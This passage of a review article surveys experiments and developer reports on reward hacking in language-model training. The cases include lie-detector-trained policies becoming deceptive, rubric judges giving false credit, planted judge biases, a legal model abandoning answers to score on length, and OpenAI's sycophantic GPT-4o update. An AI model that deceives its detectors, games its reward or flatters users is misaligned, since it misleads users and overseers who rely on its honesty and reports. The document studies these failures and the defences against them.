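Cundy and Gleave trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on these labels in two ways. The first was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which they used on-policy, meaning that the model learned from replies it wrote during training. They fitted a reward model to the labels, had the model being trained write eight replies to each prompt, and made the higher-scoring replies more likely. The second was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which is off-policy because the model learns only from replies already in the dataset.

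GPT-4o then judged whether replies to new questions were deceptive. It agreed with human labels 91 per cent of the time, so differences of a few percentage points may not mean much. Three of the trained models show the range of results:

| Training method | Lies caught by the detector used in labelling | Deceptive replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy (GRPO) | 95% | 8% |
| On-policy (GRPO) | 57% | 93% |
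| Off-policy (DPO) | 82% | 15% |

With on-policy training, the shift between honest and deceptive policies was abrupt. The deception rate exceeded 85 per cent once the detector caught fewer than about 75 per cent of lies, though Cundy and Gleave elsewhere put this threshold at about 70 or 60 per cent. Below the threshold, the detector used in labelling missed nearly all of the policy's lies.

Before this training, the model gave deceptive replies 22 per cent of the time. Many of these were in examples where, according to the background, someone was forcing the assistant to lie, or where the lie was trivial. The policy trained with the 95 per cent detector was therefore more honest than the original model, while the policy trained with the 57 per cent detector was far less honest.

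A more accurate detector lowers the expected reward for lying. It also leaves fewer undetected lies in the labelled data, so the reward model has fewer examples showing that such lies score well. In a further experiment, Cundy and Gleave used a reward model that had access to the exact reward for each reply and so learned this more easily. The policy then needed a more accurate detector to stay honest. They expect larger reward models to learn from fewer examples too, which could raise the required accuracy. But larger models also improved the detector, and tests on policies with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend.

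Catching more lies means accepting more false alarms. The detector caught about 68 per cent of lies when it wrongly flagged one truthful reply in a thousand, and about 91 per cent when it wrongly flagged one in a hundred. For 60,000 truthful replies, that change would increase the number sent unnecessarily to the expert reviewers from about 60 to about 600, which may be acceptable in return for moving to the safer side of the threshold. Catching more than 99 per cent of lies would mean wrongly flagging over 10 per cent of truthful replies.

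Exploration is the second factor. A policy that writes several replies to the same question can discover which kinds of lie score well. DPO provides only one truthful and one deceptive reply per question, which makes such a pattern harder to learn. The DPO policy's deception rate stayed below 25 per cent at realistic levels of detector accuracy and rose gradually as the detector got worse. With a detector that catches 82 per cent of lies, labellers following the stated rewards would prefer the lie in about 23 per cent of pairs. The DPO policy's rate of 15 per cent is not far from that, so it may have learned mainly how often labellers preferred lies. However, the comparison does not completely isolate exploration, because GRPO also differed from DPO in using a reward model.

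The third factor is the KL penalty, which kept the policy close to a reference model. The researchers had first trained that model to imitate the labellers' preferred replies, and it rarely lied. With a detector that caught about 70 per cent of lies, the policy gave deceptive replies about 90 per cent of the time under a weak penalty and almost never under a strong one. The penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 90 per cent of lies, and it made no significant difference with DPO.

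These results fit Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty works like early stopping, because a policy held near an honest model will stay mostly honest. The penalty would not give this protection if the reference model were deceptive. Cundy and Gleave note that developers have been training reasoning models with weaker penalties, so those models may get less of this protection.

They recommend detectors that catch more than 90 per cent of lies, off-policy methods, a strong penalty tied to a trusted model, and a monitor that is not used in training. They also tested a cheaper scheme that penalises every flagged reply without sending it to a reviewer. It mostly produced honest policies when the detector caught 80 to 90 per cent of lies. In early results, deception rose again when the detector caught more than 90 per cent. At that level, false alarms caused the scheme to penalise many truthful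 replies too.

These results come from one dataset with simulated labellers. Every reply was either true or false, with no score for usefulness, and the test questions resembled the training questions. The exact threshold may differ in other settings.

### Rewarding a model for correcting its errors

A model can also say something false without contradicting any information it has been given. Such errors are often called hallucinations. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open 12-billion-parameter model from Google, to deal with them in long factual answers on subjects such as biology, law and history.

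Their classifiers also read activations. One pair found factual claims in an answer and estimated whether each was false. When a claim looked doubtful, the policy could keep, withdraw or correct it. Two more classifiers scored the withdrawals and corrections, and reinforcement learning rewarded the policy for high scores. The reward also depended on whether the response was readable and on topic. The researchers trained the classifiers on examples that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, had checked using web searches.

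The complete system reduced false claims by 58 per cent. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the trained policy making fewer errors in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the answer was being written, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The original model, without any training, achieved a reduction of about 31 per cent when it used the same error detector and inserted its own corrections.

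A policy could reduce its errors by making fewer claims, just as the Qwen model became safer by refusing. Prasad and colleagues found little change in the number of claims, which averaged 63.6 per answer before training and 63.4 after. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini picked the trained model's answer 50.9 per cent of the time, so the answers had not become noticeably worse in other ways. Scores on most standard tests also stayed about the same.

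Gemini supplied both the classifiers' training labels and the final verdicts, so the evaluation could miss mistakes the classifiers had learned from Gemini's labels. The researchers checked samples by hand, which makes a large error of this kind less likely.

Prasad and colleagues attribute their success partly to running the reward classifiers on the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so that the policy could raise its reward only by changing its text. But Cundy and Gleave's detector also read the original model's activations, and many of their policies still became deceptive. A more important difference between the experiments may be what the labels rewarded. In the lie-detector experiment, an undetected lie received twice the reward of a truthful answer. Gemini's labels gave no such bonus for false claims, so a false claim could increase the policy's reward only when a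 classifier made a mistake.

### Independent checks across the three traits

| Study | Use of the classifier | Independent check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welbl and colleagues | Filtering and steering | Human ratings | Toxicity fell, but most remaining alarms were false |
| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | Only reward | Two other models | Safety rose, but the model refused almost everything |
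| Al Nahian and colleagues | Reward or steering | The researchers' own labels | Conduct improved in some games and with some wordings |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Mainly ruling actions out | Human labels in the games' code | Harm fell by 39% |
| Cundy and Gleave | Labelling data for training | GPT-4o, checked against people | Honesty rose or fell, depending mainly on the detector and training method |
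| Prasad and colleagues | Reward, error detection and best-of-n | Gemini, which also labelled the training data | False claims fell by 58%, 10 points of it from the trained policy alone |

The target trait improved in all six studies, at least under some conditions. It clearly got worse only in Cundy and Gleave's on-policy training with a weak detector. Six studies are too few to estimate how often the target trait gets worse in practice, especially because Cundy and Gleave designed their rewards to give the model an incentive to lie.

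These studies don't establish that toxicity is a safer target than honesty, because they differ in too many other ways. The toxicity and game experiments mostly used classifiers to filter or steer, while Cundy and Gleave used reinforcement learning with a reward for successful deception. Cundy and Gleave's results are better evidence about which conditions matter, because they changed the detector's accuracy or the KL penalty while keeping the task and data the same.

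Toxicity, moral conduct and honesty differ in how much of the evidence is available to a classifier. An insult is usually visible in the text. Whether an action in a game is cruel may depend on what happens next, and whether a statement is true depends on facts outside it. Hendrycks and colleagues' classifier received only a description of the action, which helps explain why the human labels worked so much better. The lie detector had access to activations from a model whose input included the background information, and it could detect more than 90 per cent of lies with few false alarms.

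## Model experiments with language-model judges and written rubrics

A toxicity classifier or a lie detector scores a single trait, but good medical advice has to be accurate, complete, relevant and safe. What that requires differs by question, so a common approach is to write a rubric for each question and prompt a language model to grade answers against it. Developers don't have to train a new classifier, but the judge is still a trained model that makes mistakes, and its score is the training signal.

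### How a rubric becomes a reward

The judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion. Criteria with positive weights describe what an answer should do, and those with negative weights describe faults. An answer earns the weight of each positive criterion it meets, plus the absolute value of the weight for each fault it avoids. The reward is this sum divided by the total of the weights' absolute values, which gives a number between 0 and 1.

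*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a rubric for a question about the age at which children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. The example below contains shortened versions of two of the rubric's 16 criteria, an invented third criterion and invented weights.

| Answer | Gives the usual age range (5) | Lists at least three anatomical reasons (3) | Contains a false medical claim (−2) | Reward |
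|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age range only | Yes | No | No | 0.7 |
| Age range and two reasons | Yes | No | No | 0.7 |
| Age range, three reasons and a false claim about treatment | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.8 |

The first answer scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7 and the third scores (5 + 3 + 0)/10 = 0.8. Every verdict is correct, yet the answer with the false claim scores highest because the rubric gives more weight to the list than to accuracy. An inaccurate judge could cause a different problem by counting two reasons as three, which would raise the second answer's reward to 1.0.

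The real rubric also required a section titled "Upper Age Limit" and the exact phrase "ligament laxity", even though another criterion was that the answer be brief. A parent asking the question would probably not mind if the answer left out both. During training, the policy normally receives only the question, so it has to learn by trial and error which habits raise its score.

### Weak and strong training judges

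Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the judge's mistakes from the rubric's. They used GRPO, as in the lie-detector experiment, to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own rubric.

In each subject, the researchers trained one policy with a weak judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The strong judge costs substantially more to run, which is partly why developers often use weak ones. A panel of three leading models that played no part in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers against the same rubrics.

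The main measure was the exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. If the newly credited criteria are worth 20 points and all three members reject criteria worth 8 of those points, the rate is 40 per cent.

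| Training run | Judge's agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Weak judge, medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak judge, science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong judge, medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong judge, science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the new credit the policies received was false by the panel's standard. This count is conservative because all three panel members had to reject a criterion. But the rate is a share of new credit, so it can also rise when real gains shrink. Shrinking gains seem to explain part of the rise in medicine, where the panel's score for the weak-judge policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising.

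Results were similar on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The weak-judge policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. The strong-judge policy reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score. On both measures, the weak-judge policy still ended better than it started, so the main result is score inflation with a modest decline at the end.

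The larger medical policies, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points. Gao and colleagues had likewise found that a larger policy exploited a reward model about as much as a smaller one.

Because a developer may not be able to afford a panel, Mahmoud and colleagues tested a check that uses only the policy. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became under the policy when the rubric was removed. The average difference per token estimates the KL divergence between the policy's answers with and without the rubric. A small difference suggests the policy already writes much as it would if it could see the rubric. In all four runs, this measure reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's highest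 score, whereas the weak judge's score never indicated when to stop training.

In the same test, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when it was given the medical rubrics, about twice the best score that the weak-judge policy achieved without them. A low rubric score therefore often means that the model failed to predict the rubric's contents, not that it lacked the knowledge.

### Where the judges gave false credit

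Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model describe why each false credit occurred, then sorted 53,447 cases into three groups of roughly equal size:

- In 36 per cent, the judge accepted part of a compound requirement, such as two reasons where the criterion asked for three.
- In 35 per cent, it credited something the answer had left unstated, for example an explanation of why a treatment was necessary when the answer had only recommended it.
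- In 29 per cent, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim.

The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly identical for both and hardly changed during training. A better judge seems to make fewer mistakes of the same kinds. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones should reduce the errors caused by compound criteria, whichever judge the developer uses.

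### A strong judge with an incomplete rubric

A perfect judge could still reward bad answers if the rubric left out something important. To check for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge against answers from the original model. The same three panel models judged the pairs twice, once with the rubrics and once without.

With the rubrics, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions. Without them, they preferred the original on 78.4 per cent. (Leaving out ties, the detailed counts give about 86 and 82 per cent.) The judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 without using the rubrics:

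| Quality | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

If these overall ratings are right, the run is a case of overoptimisation, even though the judge applied the rubrics fairly accurately. It resembles measure fixation in public services, where staff met a target but neglected what it didn't cover.

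The likely reason is that it is easier to list what an answer should include than all the ways it could go wrong. In a sample of 500 rubrics, 90.2 per cent of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6 per cent depended on the absence of errors or other faults. Over training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of absence criteria it satisfied fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations, since they did not train a policy on rubrics with a different balance.

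The judges' instructions may explain some of the decline in the ratings. Mahmoud and colleagues told the rubric-free judges to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The correctness scale also counted errors, so an answer with three times as many claims would score lower even if the same proportion were true. Meeting more of the criteria that reward including something was associated with more false claims, but not with a higher proportion of them. A patient may well be worse off with four false statements than with one, but a model can make more false statements without knowing less medicine.

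The harm was smaller on HealthBench questions, where answers grew less and the same policy's overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. Across the four main runs, the strong judge reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. It therefore helped with overall quality as well as with false credits, but it did not make the trained models preferable to the originals.

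### Biases planted in a judge

A real judge may have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by introducing one bias at a time. Their reward was an ordinary rubric score from a language-model judge, plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a set format. Because the researchers recorded the rubric score separately, they could see when the policy began to exploit the bonus.

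Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two datasets, one of general instructions and one of medical questions. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. It never took up blessings on the instruction data or the set format on the medical data. They suggest that these behaviours were too rare for the policy to discover in time. This fits the earlier point that training can't reinforce what the policy never writes.

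In the six successful cases, the timing depended on whether the feature already accompanied good answers. The researchers measured this over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, the odds of the feature appearing in a good answer divided by the odds of it appearing in a poor one. A ratio of 1 means the feature was equally common in both.

| Planted bias | Dataset | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
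|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 0.57 | 460 |
| Set format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Particular words | Medical | 0.91 | 91 |
| Blessings | Medical | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |

Training that reinforces good answers also reinforces features that often appear in them, so those features become common before the bonus has much effect. Self-praise appeared mostly in poor answers and took far longer to spread. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

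Training with the three planted biases that the model exploited left scores below their starting level in four of six cases, and in the other two raised them less than unbiased training did. Training on the medical rubrics without a planted bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for particular words or blessings, the score rose only to 44.4 and 43.2, respectively, and with a bonus for self-praise it fell to 36.1. On a test of following instructions, unbiased training raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3, while training with each of the three biases lowered it to between 23.7 and 27.3.

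Wang and colleagues also tried to detect the change from training records that did not reveal the bonus. A language-model agent that compared early answers with late ones identified exploitation in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. A simpler monitor that examined each step separately missed it in three runs. Self-praise may look harmless in any one answer, and the warning sign is a large increase in its frequency.

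These experiments show how a policy responds to a judge's bias, but they don't measure how large the biases of real judges are. A fixed bonus for one easily detected feature is also a simpler target than most natural biases.

### Legal answers rewarded for citations and length

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, report a more dramatic failure, in which a legal model largely stopped answering the question. Their reward was a fixed formula, with no rubric or judge. It counted citations, legal jargon and words, put the counts on a common scale, and weighted them 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. It did not check whether the answer was correct or whether the model had answered at all.

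Qwen3-8B was trained on yes-or-no legal questions and instructed to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". On 320 test questions, its accuracy against the benchmark's labels fell from 50.0 per cent before training to 7.2 per cent after. The whole drop came from missing or badly formatted answers, as the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0 to 10.9 per cent. Accuracy among properly formatted answers rose from 55.6 to 65.7 per cent, but only about 35 responses contained one after training, too few to tell whether the model's legal reasoning had changed.

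Sahoo and Shenk describe this as strategic abstention, and they argue mathematically that a policy loses no reward under such a formula by never committing to an answer. They also give a more mundane explanation, which is that many responses probably ran out of room before reaching the answer line. Responses could contain at most 256 tokens, but the formula still rewarded extra words beyond that limit, and responses averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training. Testing the same model with a higher limit would show which explanation is right, but they had not done this.

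Either way, the model gamed the formula, since the score rose while the answers became useless. The result is weak evidence about rubric rewards in general, because a rubric could include a criterion for giving a definite answer, and even the formula could have required the answer first.

### Training on part of the rubric

Yang and colleagues' remedy, Rubric Dropout, leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step. A policy that opens every answer with a tidy summary may satisfy a criterion about organisation on thousands of questions. If that criterion counts only some of the time, the habit raises the score less reliably. The judge scores all 16 answers to a question against the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable.

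Suppose two answers each beat the group's average by 4 points on the full rubric. The first gets its whole lead from one heavily weighted criterion, and the second leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50 per cent chance of surviving dropout, both leads average 2 points. But the first answer's lead is either 4 or 0, while the second's is between 1 and 3 about 88 per cent of the time. Dropout therefore makes the reward noisier for answers that depend on one criterion, which should make the model slower to learn tricks that exploit it. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not an established explanation.

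They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a more capable model, graded answers to separate test questions to provide a gold score. Without dropout, the largest model's gold score on medical questions peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same answers climbed to 72 per cent. The table shows the average gold score between steps 400 and 600.

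| Model and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion parameters, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion parameters, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion parameters, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

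Dropout mostly reduced the later decline and did little to raise the best score. In science, the largest model's gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. A developer who could identify the peak and stop training there would gain much less from dropout. In medicine, dropping about 60 per cent of the criteria left the largest model's score half a point below its score without dropout, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained.

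The smaller gains in the table may be chance, because nearly every setting was trained only once. The researchers repeated one run, for the 4-billion-parameter medical model with half the criteria dropped, and the two scores were 26.2 and 23.1. The table reports 26.2, which is 3 points above the run without dropout, but 23.1 is no better than that run. The science gains of 5 to 7 points are more convincing, and no dropout setting in the table did worse than training without dropout.

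The researchers also tried dropping similarly worded criteria together, since a near-duplicate left in place can keep rewarding the same habit. This raised the gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8 again comes from the repeated medical case, where ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher in the earlier pair of runs.

Dropout needs no extra calls because the judge already grades the whole rubric in one call, whereas an ensemble of reward models has to score each answer several times. Using Yang and colleagues' gold judge for training would cost at least 20 times as much as using GPT-4o-mini, at the prices they list. However, dropout can't add a criterion that is missing from the rubric.

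### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried to find criteria missing from a rubric before training. A language model first writes a rubric for a question. An attacker (the same model with different instructions) then tries to write an answer that passes every criterion but fails the task. In one example, the rubric checked only that the answer named Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also placed Paris in Asia received full marks.

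The model then judges quality without seeing the rubric. If it confirms the fault, it revises the criteria. The new rubric replaces the old one only if it gives the bad answer a lower score and passes a review. The process runs for up to seven rounds, but ends early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The repaired rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for rubrics written in one go and 74.0 per cent for the best rival method. Having the attacker write out a complete bad answer seems to matter, because accuracy was 71.7 per cent when the attacker only described possible faults. The average rubric grew only from 4.4 criteria to 4.7 on one group of tests, so the improvement came mainly from better criteria.

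The researchers then trained three policies on 2,000 questions with each kind of rubric. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons, but the margins varied. On a test that corrects for answer length, the smallest policy beat a reference model 15.6 per cent of the time before training, 18.2 per cent after training on the one-go rubrics and 24.3 per cent after training on the repaired ones. The most capable policy's win rates were 40.0, 41.7 and 42.4 per cent, and the best rival to the repaired rubrics reached 42.2 per cent.

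Most of the extra computation happens before training, when each question may require many calls to a language model. The process stopped early for more than half of the questions. The repaired rubrics can then be used for the whole training run without further extra computation.

Yang and colleagues call their evidence about gaming indirect. They compared finished policies and did not track whether the training score rose faster than a gold-standard score. The gains after correcting for length and style suggest that the policies were not just writing more. But the same model served as attacker, quality judge and repairer, so any fault it overlooks would probably remain after every round.

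### Language models as the gold standard

Most of these training experiments used language models to judge whether the trained policies had improved. Exceptions included the legal experiment, which used a benchmark's answer labels. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, but a model decided which criteria each answer met. As with the earlier gold models, if the evaluating model shared a bias with the training judge, the evaluation would miss it.

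Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each subject. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally and reaches 100 when every verdict matches. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, within the range of agreement between human graders. The strong training judge scored about the same as the panel, with 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, while the weak judge scored 76.3 and 74.5.

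The finding about weak judges therefore has some human support, since the experts also agreed with the weak judge less often. The finding about strong judges is less secure. The experts' verdicts give no general reason to trust the panel over the strong judge when the panel rejected a criterion that the judge credited, so some of the 15 to 28 per cent exploitation rate under the strong judge could be the panel's error. The experts also graded answers from older GPT-4 models rather than from policies trained against a judge for hundreds of steps, where a judge's reliability is most in doubt.

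Yang and colleagues argued in *Rubric Dropout* that a constant bias in the gold judge could not make its score fall while the training judge's score rose. That is correct, but a bias can grow as the answers change. If the gold judge dislikes templates more than readers do, its score will fall too far as templates spread. Every answer from the largest model also reached the length limit late in the science run without dropout, so some of the 21.5-point fall may reflect answers that were cut off, as in the legal experiment.

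The most surprising result, that judges without a rubric preferred the original medical model, depends most on the judgement of language models. The check against experts covered only verdicts on single criteria, not overall preferences between two answers. Doctors and patients might object less than the judges did to the extra length, or more to the false claims.

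## Developers' reports on deployed systems

Millions of people use commercial chatbots, and they sometimes notice habits that no test was designed to detect. When a company traces such a habit to the model's training and publishes the findings, we get evidence about models that are much larger than those in most of the experiments and are trained on several rewards at once. Such reports are rare, and most contain fewer measurements than a research paper would.

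### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that staff then began checking for verbal tics, and that a safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

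Mentions of the creatures became more common still with GPT-5.4, a few months later. ChatGPT let users pick a personality, and the one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin". Mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. The personality's instructions, which asked for playful language, explained only part of the difference.

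OpenAI had also trained the model with a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The answers with these words tended to receive a higher Nerdy reward in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they audited. If the words had no effect on the reward, we would expect roughly half. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets or the size of the difference in scores.

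The comparison also does not show whether the word itself raised the reward. Answers that mention a goblin are probably more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing only the creature in each answer and scoring the answer again, but reports no such test. Either way, the policy becomes more likely to produce answers with creatures.

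The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the model also mentioned goblins without them. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both settings. To illustrate with invented numbers, if mentions rose from 10 to 40 per thousand Nerdy answers, they would rise from about 1 to 4 per thousand other answers. The same parameters produce both kinds of answer, so an update that makes goblin mentions more likely in one setting can easily make them more likely in the other.

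The habit also spread through reused outputs. Developers often collect a model's answers and train that model or its successor to imitate them, a form of supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI describes a loop in which playful answers earned high rewards, some of those answers mentioned creatures, and the policy then mentioned creatures more often. Some of its answers went into the fine-tuning data, and training on them reinforced the habit even without the reward. The data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Staff also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate.

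OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. For Codex, OpenAI added a written instruction not to talk about goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction. It suppresses the habit without changing the model's parameters, and OpenAI published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

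This case is hard to assign to any of the three outcomes because OpenAI doesn't report how far the Nerdy reward rose or whether the answers became better or worse examples of the intended style. OpenAI does not claim that playfulness, accuracy or users' satisfaction fell, and it acknowledges that some people found the goblins delightful. It also didn't publish anything like the separate rubric score that Wang and colleagues recorded in their planted-bias experiments. The case is good evidence that rewarding one quality can make an unrequested one common, including in settings where the reward never applied, but it isn't evidence of overoptimisation.

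### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

An update to GPT-4o caused more serious harm by making the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI began releasing it to ChatGPT users on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Sycophancy is a kind of gaming under the definition used in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, because the model exploits the quirks of its human evaluators instead of improving its answers.

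OpenAI trains ChatGPT on a weighted set of reward signals. In choosing them, it considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published guidelines, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Reinforcement learning has to score answers that no user has rated, so this signal presumably came from a model fitted to past ratings, though OpenAI does not describe how the signal worked.

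The new signal was often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believed that the update's changes, taken together, had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how ChatGPT used fresher data and memory, the feature that lets it draw on earlier conversations. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it generally did.

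Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately, but together they could still do harm. In an invented example, the main reward scores a frank answer 2 points above a flattering one, and two changes each add 1.2 points to the flattering answer. With either change alone, the frank answer still leads by 0.8 points. With both, the flattering answer leads by 0.4 points, and training starts to make flattery more common even though the main reward is as accurate as before.

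OpenAI called this explanation an "early assessment". Its initial post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had given a simpler one, that OpenAI had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer who had found that post thin, compared the longer account to a good postmortem of a service outage. Like such a postmortem, the account reconstructs events in detail but does not test its explanation by experiment.

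### Why the tests before release missed it

OpenAI ran several kinds of checks before releasing the update. The model generally did well on automated evaluations of its abilities and behaviour, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users.

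The company also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. However, the test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it partly repeated the measure already used in the new reward and was a poor gold standard for this change.

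Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Managers weighed this vague warning against several favourable numbers and released the update. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, let some volunteers try new versions earlier, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B results are good.

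This is probably a case of overoptimisation. The early users' approval suggests that the proxy rose, while the model became less honest and gave worse advice, so OpenAI brought back the earlier version. This conclusion relies on the judgement of users and staff, because OpenAI published no rate of sycophancy for either version and no record of the rewards during training.

### Graders of helpfulness and length

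Two Chinese developers have reported noticing similar trouble with learned graders during training. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model that anyone can download. People had downloaded it 10.9 million times when Scientific American published *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

DeepSeek trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, using an earlier DeepSeek model as the judge. The judge compared each pair four times with the answers in random order. The team kept only the pairs with a clear winner and made sure preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall. Despite these precautions, when the team trained a policy on this reward model, the policy's reward kept rising while its performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell.

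A reasoning model's Codeforces results got worse when it was trained against a reward model. This is overoptimisation if the target trait includes solving hard problems, as it did for this model. The reward model was trained only on questions that needed no extended reasoning, which may be why optimising for its scores did not preserve programming skill. The Codeforces results do not show whether ordinary conversation also got worse.

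Guo and colleagues responded by using the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning. Over the whole stage, the model's Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029, and its score on ArenaHard, a test of general helpfulness with a language-model judge, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. Neither gain is clear evidence that using the reward model briefly improved the answers. The stage also used rule-based rewards for maths and code, which could explain the higher Codeforces rating. ArenaHard resembles the proxy because the team had used its prompt format to produce the reward model's training labels.

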